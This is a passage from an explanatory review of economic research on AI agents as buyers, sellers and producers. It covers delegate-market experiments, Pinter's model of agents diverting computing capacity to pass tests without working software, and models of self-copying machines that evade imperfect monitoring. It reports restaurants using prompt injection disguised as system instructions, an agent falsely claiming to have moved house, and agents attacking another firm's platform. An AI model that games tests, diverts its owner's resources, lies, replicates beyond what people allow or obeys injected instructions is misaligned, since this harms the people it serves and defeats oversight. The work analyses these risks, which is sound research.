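where $P$ is the price, $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets all her requirements and 0 if it doesn't, and $V$ is twice the average price of the items. Suppose that her dinner would cost $20 at any restaurant. The right dinner then leaves her $20 better off, and the wrong one leaves her $20 worse off, so a delegate has to be right more than half the time to be any use to her. Real diners are more forgiving. Someone who wanted live music and didn't get it has still had dinner, so this measure exaggerates what a wrong choice costs.

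Bansal and colleagues compared the agents' results with the best possible outcome, in which every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all her requirements. When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to that outcome. They had to ask the businesses about prices and extras, so this is good evidence for Shahidi's claim that agents can gather information with little effort. Welfare was lower when the agents had to write their own queries for an ordinary keyword search, but the leading commercial models still did better than a simple rule of buying the cheapest matching menu without checking the extras.

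When Bansal and colleagues lengthened the list of search results from three businesses to a hundred, customers' welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

The likely cause is a strong preference for the first offer. In all the models, Bansal and colleagues found a bias that made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. They suspect that an agent with a long list writes to more unsuitable businesses, receives more bad offers early on and accepts one of them. Much of the case for using agents is that they have time to wait for the next offer, whereas a busy person might sensibly take the first decent one. If the bias persists in open markets, businesses will have more reason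 to reply quickly than to lower their prices.

Bansal and colleagues also let restaurants cheat. Some claimed fake awards or invented thousands of satisfied customers, and some warned of food poisoning at their competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands about which restaurant to choose in their descriptions, disguised as system instructions to customers' agents. The paper reports vulnerabilities across the models. Together with the rewritten descriptions in Allouah's mock shop, these results mean that sellers can influence agents both honestly and dishonestly, and a customer who never sees the page can't tell which has happened.

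The welfare measure excludes what the businesses earn, so a lower price counts as a gain even when it only moves money from businesses to buyers. A result that is "close to optimal" by this measure is therefore good for buyers but not necessarily efficient.

### When the seller knows more

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer often can't tell whether she needed it or even received it, as with an expensive car repair. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market for such services in which GPT-5.1 plays all four sellers and all four buyers. The trades are not real, but the rules fix everyone's payoff, so welfare is easy to calculate.

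Each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems. An expensive repair costs 6 and fixes both kinds. A successful repair is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market receives 1.6. If sellers always choose the right repair, the average cost is 4 and the average gain from each trade is 6. If they always choose the cheap one, half the repairs fail and the average gain is 3. Without rules, a selfish seller does the cheap repair and charges for the expensive one.

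In single-round markets without rules, buyers avoided every kind of seller except those instructed to maximise both sides' total payoff. All buyers took part when a liability rule forced sellers to solve the problem. In 16-round markets, prices fell and most buyers took part even without liability. The table shows the efficiency of these longer markets, where 0% means nobody trades and 100% is the most that trade could achieve. The human figures come from a 2011 experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter with almost the same rules. "Verifiable repairs" means the buyer can see which repair she got, and "reputation" means she can recognise a seller she has dealt with before.

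| Sellers | No rules | No rules, reputation | Verifiable repairs | Verifiable repairs, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 14% | 34% | 46% |
| AI, no stated objective | 47% | 78% | 9% | 50% |
| AI, own payoff | 50% | 19% | 20% | 35% |
| AI, fairness | 89% | 85% | 75% | 83% |
| AI, total payoff of both sides | 87% | 85% | 95% | 84% |

The sellers' objective mattered far more than the market rules. Sellers told to be fair or to maximise the total payoff rarely left a big problem unsolved, and their markets outperformed the human ones in every column of the table. Sellers that pursued their own payoff, or had no stated objective, cheated most of the time. Human markets became much more efficient when repairs were verifiable, but AI markets didn't reliably improve.

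The middle two rows are less reliable than the bottom two. In three of their eight entries, efficiency was about 50% even though sellers left at least 99% of big problems unsolved. Under the game's rules, such a market should average no more than about 32%. The selfish sellers' average across the four settings, 31%, is more believable than any single entry. The human row is also on a slightly different scale, because human sellers without customers received 1.6 as well, which left less to gain from trading.

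Without rules or reputation, sellers that maximised the total payoff lost about 0.8 each per round because they set their prices too low. Hardly any business would let its agent pursue that objective for long. Fairness was more promising, since fair sellers earned 0.85 per round and selfish ones 0.54 when repairs were verifiable and there was no reputation. But all four sellers in a market had the same instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what one selfish seller could earn among three fair ones.

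The buyers' delegates were also at fault. A careful buyer who can see which repair she got would look for a seller that makes the same profit on both repairs, since that seller has no reason to choose the wrong one. GPT-5.1 mostly looked for low prices. With no rules and selfish sellers that buyers could recognise, the four buyers together earned 55 over 16 rounds, less than the 102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. Real markets have courts and repair guarantees, and the liability results suggest that delegates will need them at least as much as people do.

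### A market with real goods

The trades in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) were real. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee got a budget of $100, and AI agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack, a messaging service. Owners couldn't intervene or approve a deal, so the trades were binding in the sense used here. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

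Anthropic ran three more markets with the same people and items, but nobody exchanged goods in those. In the real market and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each owner's agent was equally likely to use Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The owners didn't know that the models differed.

In the mixed markets, owners with Opus completed about two more deals than owners with Haiku, a large gap given that the average participant in the real market made only about five. Across all four markets, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

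These price differences only move money between colleagues, so they don't make the market less efficient. A drop in the total number of deals would, but Opus agents may have made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The four markets produced 782 deals, about 196 each, so there is no obvious sign that the weaker agents reduced trade overall.

Owners hardly noticed the difference, rating the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. With so few people, that could be chance. Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents may not realise they are losing out. But these people saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, so they may have cared more about which things they ended up with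 than about two or three dollars. In an open market, owners would see only one result, which would make it even harder to know when to switch to a better agent.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference either. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Some agents also made mistakes that would not show up in prices. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another falsely claimed to have just moved into a new home while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog.

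Open markets would be less cooperative than this one. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic supplied both the money they spent and all the agents. Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive, and that businesses might optimise their offers to attract agents or try to manipulate them. The mock shop and the simulated restaurants show what such tactics could look like.

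Nobody in *Project Deal* haggled in person, so the experiment compares stronger agents with weaker ones but doesn't compare using an agent with haggling for oneself. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose an owner would need 15 minutes to arrange each of five deals herself and values her time at $30 an hour. Using an agent would save her about $32 worth of time, after subtracting ten minutes for the interview. If she haggles as well as Opus does, a Haiku agent would cost her about $13 in worse prices, so she would still come out ahead unless it also bought something she didn't need, such as a second snowboard.

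## Firms whose AI agents divert resources

The delegates in those experiments bought and sold finished goods. Firms also give AI agents computing capacity for production, and an agent may use some of it for a purpose its owner doesn't want. A coding agent, for example, can use it to get software past the tests without making it work. Misspecified buyers can distort prices, as the two-trader economy showed, but when an agent produces goods, prices might also restrain it, because the capacity it diverts could have earned money.

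In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a working paper dated 25 November 2026, Pinter (2026) examines how strong this restraint is. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, but the paper's views are the author's and not necessarily those of the BIS. The paper presents a theoretical model and uses no data from real firms.

### An agent with two goals

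The economy has a very large number of identical firms, each with computing capacity $A$. An AI agent puts an amount $a$ into useful work and diverts the rest, $b=A-a$. The owner then hires workers and sells the output. Afterwards, a common loss may destroy part of every firm's output, and this becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of agents harming firms other than their own.

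The agent chooses $b$ to maximise

$$m(X)\,\Pi(A-b)+f(b).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the firm's profit before any loss, and $X$ is total diversion by all agents. The factor $m(X)$ is the share of income that people can expect to keep. If a common loss has probability $q(X)=1-e^{-\xi X}$ and leaves a fraction $\rho$ of output, then $m(X)=1-(1-\rho)\,q(X)$, which falls as $X$ rises. The last term is a score that the owner doesn't value, such as the number of tests passed. Pinter uses $f(b)=\psi\ln(1+b/b_0)$, where $\psi$ is the weight on the score and $b_0$ determines how quickly further diversion adds less to it.

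If the agent diverts a little more capacity, it gives up $m(X)\Pi'(A-b)$ in expected profit and gains $f'(b)$ in score, per unit diverted. At the best choice these are equal, since otherwise a small shift one way or the other would help:

$$m(X)\,\Pi'(A-b)=\frac{\psi}{b_0+b}.$$

The agent treats wages and $X$ as given because its firm is too small to affect them. If diverting even the first unit would add less to the agent's score than it would take from profit, the agent diverts nothing. A misspecified objective therefore doesn't always lead to bad behaviour.

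The owner knows the agent's objective but can't change it or undo the allocation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerned objectives that omit something the owner values. The objective of Pinter's agent does include profit, which is the only reason prices can restrain the agent. If its objective included only the score, the agent would divert everything at any wage.

### How wages restrain diversion

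A firm with $L$ workers produces $zL^{\ell}a^{\gamma}$, where $z$ is productivity and the exponents $\ell$ and $\gamma$ add up to less than 1. When agents everywhere divert more, workers have less useful computing to work with, and firms want fewer of them at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until firms hire them all again. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable. Once the labour market clears, its marginal profit is

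$$\Pi'(a)=\gamma T a^{\gamma-1},$$

where $T$ combines productivity and the number of workers. This rises as $a$ falls, which gives each agent a reason to return some capacity to useful work.

In Pinter's numerical illustration, $\ell=0.4$, $\gamma=0.2$ and $A=T=1$. If agents diverted half of all capacity, output and wages would fall by 13% and the marginal profit of useful capacity would rise by 74%. Most of that rise would occur because useful capacity had become scarce within each firm, which would raise the marginal profit by 59% even at an unchanged wage. The fall in wages accounts for the rest, so it strengthens a restraint on diversion that would exist without it.

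Common risk works in the opposite direction. More diversion makes a loss more likely, so $m(X)$ falls and useful work counts for less in the agent's objective. The score keeps its full value, because the agent has still passed the test even if the firm later loses the income. If the loss reduced the value of useful work and the value of the score in the same proportion, this feedback would disappear.

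### One equilibrium or three

With risk held fixed, the model has exactly one equilibrium. When risk depends on diversion, the agents' choices must also add up to the total $X$ that they expected when they made them. For the illustration, Pinter sets $b_0=0.1$, $\psi=0.023$, $\xi=5$ and $\rho=0.01$, and the condition becomes

$$\left(0.01+0.99\,e^{-5X}\right)\cdot 0.2\,(1-X)^{-0.8}=\frac{0.023}{0.1+X}.$$

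It has three solutions. The table gives what they imply, with output at zero diversion set to 100.

| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss | Chance of a common loss | Expected income after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 14% | 86 |
| 35% | 92 | 83% | 16 |
| 87% | 66 | 99% | 1.5 |

The technology and the agents' objectives are the same in all three rows. If agents expect little diversion, useful work is worthwhile and they divert little. If they expect a lot, they also expect the firm to lose its income, which makes the score more attractive relative to useful work. Without common risk, the only equilibrium would have diversion of about 1.4%.

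The middle equilibrium is fragile. If agents expect slightly more than 35% diversion and choose accordingly, total diversion exceeds their forecast, and they raise their next forecast further above 35%. Pinter notes that this describes a rule for updating forecasts, not how a real economy would adjust.

A small increase in the weight $\psi$ in the objective can raise diversion sharply. When $\psi$ is above about 0.0272, only the high-diversion equilibrium remains, so an economy in the low-diversion equilibrium would jump from about 15% diversion to about 90%. When $\psi$ is below 0.020, zero diversion is an equilibrium, but just below 0.020 a high-diversion equilibrium also exists.

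These outcomes depend on extreme assumptions. Even in the last row, firms produce two thirds of what they could, and nearly all the harm comes from a loss that destroys 99% of output. Pinter proves that there is only one equilibrium whenever

$$\frac{\xi(1-\rho)(A+b_0)}{4(1-\gamma)}<1.$$

In the illustration the left side is 1.7. A less destructive loss, or one less sensitive to diversion, would bring it below 1.

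### Why owners install too much capacity

In a second version of the model, owners first decide how much capacity to buy. They foresee what their own agents will do with it but take wages and the risk of a common loss as given. Pinter shows that they buy too much capacity if agents divert any resources and the risk feedback is too weak to make diversion keep growing on its own, as it does at the middle equilibrium.

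One reason is the wage effect in reverse. When all firms expand, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any single owner expected. The higher wages only move income from owners to workers. Expansion also raises the risk of a common loss, which leads agents to divert still more and so reduces useful production. The higher risk also directly harms the people whose income the loss would destroy.

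The formulas show how far off an owner's calculation can be. If owners add a little capacity in the low-diversion equilibrium above, each expects 92% of it to go to useful work, but the figure is 90% after wages adjust and 77% after risk adjusts. In Pinter's investment example, owners install one unit of capacity, although welfare would be highest at about 0.86. Installing the last bit of capacity requires giving up 0.200 in utility per unit and brings society a benefit of 0.141.

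The wage part of this result depends on whether owners commit to hiring before agents allocate capacity. If they do, owners take into account that more workers make useful computing more valuable. The first of the three reasons then no longer applies, but the two that involve risk still do.

### A second sector can reverse the result

A final product may combine software and devices made in separate sectors, each with its own AI agents. If device makers install more capacity, they produce more devices and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software then rises, making it worthwhile for software agents to return some of their diverted capacity to useful work.

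In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%. Each unit of capacity that device makers add lowers total diversion by 0.021 units, so a small expansion in devices raises welfare, and the market has underinvested in devices. Each unit added in software raises total diversion by 0.634 units, and a small cut there raises welfare. About 94% of the gain from expanding devices comes from prices and hardly any from lower risk. When Pinter varied the agents' weights on their scores across 27 combinations, expanding devices raised welfare in 25 of them but lowered total diversion in only 14.

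In this example, a charge on software capacity would therefore help, but the same charge on device capacity would do harm. A uniform charge also helps slightly. At 10% of the average marginal cost of installing capacity, it is worth as much as 0.047% more consumption. The exception also disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other, because a shortage of software then has little effect on its price. With $\ell=0.4$, this happens once the elasticity of substitution reaches 3.5.

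### Paying to check the agent

Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to earn a score with software that doesn't work. More verification lowers $\psi$ and reduces diversion. Owners may buy too much of it, even though part of the benefit goes to other firms. If all firms verify more, useful production grows and wages rise, so each owner gains less than she had expected. Without common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. With common risk, whether a cut raises welfare depends on which effect is larger.

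The result is clearer when owners move some spending from capacity to verification. If risk stayed the same, a small shift would make agents divert less and leave useful output practically unchanged, because better control would make up for the smaller capacity. The risk of a common loss therefore falls and welfare rises. This is probably the paper's most practical finding, though it holds only for small changes around the owners' best choice.

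### Parameters from language models

Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to estimate realistic magnitudes for an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central estimates were that agents would divert between 1% and 6.5% of capacity if there were no common risk, that diverting 10% would bring a 0.5% to 2.5% chance of a common loss, and that people would keep 80% to 90% of their income after such a loss.

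With these numbers, the model has a single equilibrium in all twelve cases. Agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity, the chance of a common loss is at most 1.3%, and risk feedback raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

None of this is evidence about what AI agents do. The estimates are guesses about the loyalty of AI agents made by systems of the same kind. Pinter acknowledges that low diversion is largely an input to the calculation and that the exact model versions could not be verified. If the guesses are roughly right, the calculation shows that feedback from common risk is too weak to create a second equilibrium.

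The guesses also affect the answer to the earlier question about delegates from a single supplier. A company that controls the agents of many firms, and is large enough to affect wages and risk, gains from diversion because lower demand for labour reduces its clients' wage bill. But it also bears more of the common risk that diversion creates. With the language models' central answers, the wage effect in Pinter's formula is at least four times as large as the risk effect, so concentrated control would increase diversion. With the parameters of the three-equilibrium illustration, the risk effect at the low-diversion equilibrium is more than thirty times as large as the wage effect.

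### Machines that copy themselves

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a far worse result in an economy that also has competitive prices. In their model, a machine's program is a number $h$. The machine first makes $h$ copies of itself, program included, and then uses its remaining capacity to make consumption goods. Machines last for one period, so each has to replace itself once to keep the stock constant. People decide how much electricity a machine gets and can unplug it.

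For example, suppose $H$ machines with one unit of electricity produce $4H/(H+1)$ units of output, which can be machines or consumption goods. Consumption is highest with one machine, which produces two units, one to replace itself and one for people to consume. But three machines can also sustain themselves forever by producing only their three replacements, which leaves nothing for people to consume.

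Prices select the right machines if buyers can read the programs. In this example's efficient equilibrium, electricity costs 1 per unit. Suppose machines with $h$ above 1 sell for nothing. The owner of a machine that makes 1.2 copies then gets only the 0.8 units left to consume, which doesn't cover the machine's electricity, so the owner switches it off. Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient equilibrium with such prices is stable, meaning that a few miscopied machines cannot spread through it.

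If buyers can't tell the programs apart, every machine gets the same electricity, and machines that make 1.01 copies of themselves gradually replace those that make one. This makes the efficient equilibrium unstable. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only more machines, and people consume nothing. Machines and electricity both have a price of zero, and no firm can do better. Hadfield and Koh describe this as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. Under the classical conditions, machines with different programs count as different goods, but here they have no separate markets.

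Surprisingly, good but imperfect monitoring doesn't help. Suppose buyers see how many copies a machine made, with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and larger errors are steadily rarer. They scrap all copies from any machine whose reading is higher than an honest machine could produce. A machine that makes 10% too many copies is caught half the time, and its line dies out. One that makes 1% too many is caught only 0.5% of the time, so its line still grows by about 0.5% per generation. More accurate readings only make the successful deviation smaller.

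This argument requires the largest errors to be very rare. Ely and Szentes ensure this by assuming that the probability density of errors has no jumps. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would 5% of the time catch the machine with 1% too many copies, and its line would shrink. The theorem also doesn't describe how quickly the economy collapses. In the example, the deviant line needs about 140 generations to double relative to the others, which leaves time for people to notice that they have less to consume.

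*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post about an early draft, suggests two changes to the model. Letting costs rise as machines multiply seems unlikely to save the efficient equilibrium, because higher costs would affect all machines alike and the deviant ones only have to outgrow the rest. Allowing a richer range of contracts between people and machines looks more promising.

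### Fixed and selected objectives

According to Pinter, the two models differ because Ely and Szentes let selection act on the machines' objectives, whereas Pinter's main model holds the agent's objective fixed. When the objective is fixed, a higher return to useful work changes what every agent does. When objectives vary and agents copy themselves, prices also have to determine which objectives spread, and an objective that favours copying has an advantage from the start. Selection is harmful in Ely and Szentes's economy only because buyers can't fully observe the machines' programs. If buyers can observe them fully, the efficient equilibrium can survive selection.

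It also matters who selects the AI systems. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on evolutionary arguments about AI, objects that people with foresight choose which systems to keep and may choose docile ones even in ruthless competition. It accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. Ely and Szentes's machines fall between these cases, since people buy them and supply their electricity but the machines write their successors' programs.

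In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studies which dispositions survive in a population of interacting AI agents. He simulates agents whose preferences are described in a written constitution and interpreted by a language model, and he finds that a mathematical model from evolutionary game theory is a useful approximation of such populations. Agents that enforce norms pragmatically look more promising for keeping the population aligned over time than agents that are simply altruistic or that enforce norms out of altruism. Presumably plain altruists do badly because they also help the agents that exploit them. If so, an objective that serves people well when one agent has it could still disappear from a population of agents.

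Neither Pinter nor Ely and Szentes examine what would happen if owners in Pinter's economy could replace their agents, but the formulas give some idea. In the low-diversion equilibrium, an owner with a completely faithful agent would earn about 1% more profit than her competitors, a difference that ordinary luck could easily hide. In the high-diversion equilibrium, she would earn about twice as much as her competitors before any loss. Owners who copied the most profitable firms would therefore select against diversion, most strongly where diversion was highest. If developers instead kept the models with the best test scores, they would select for a high $\psi$, and when $\psi$ is above 0.0272, only the high-diversion equilibrium remains.
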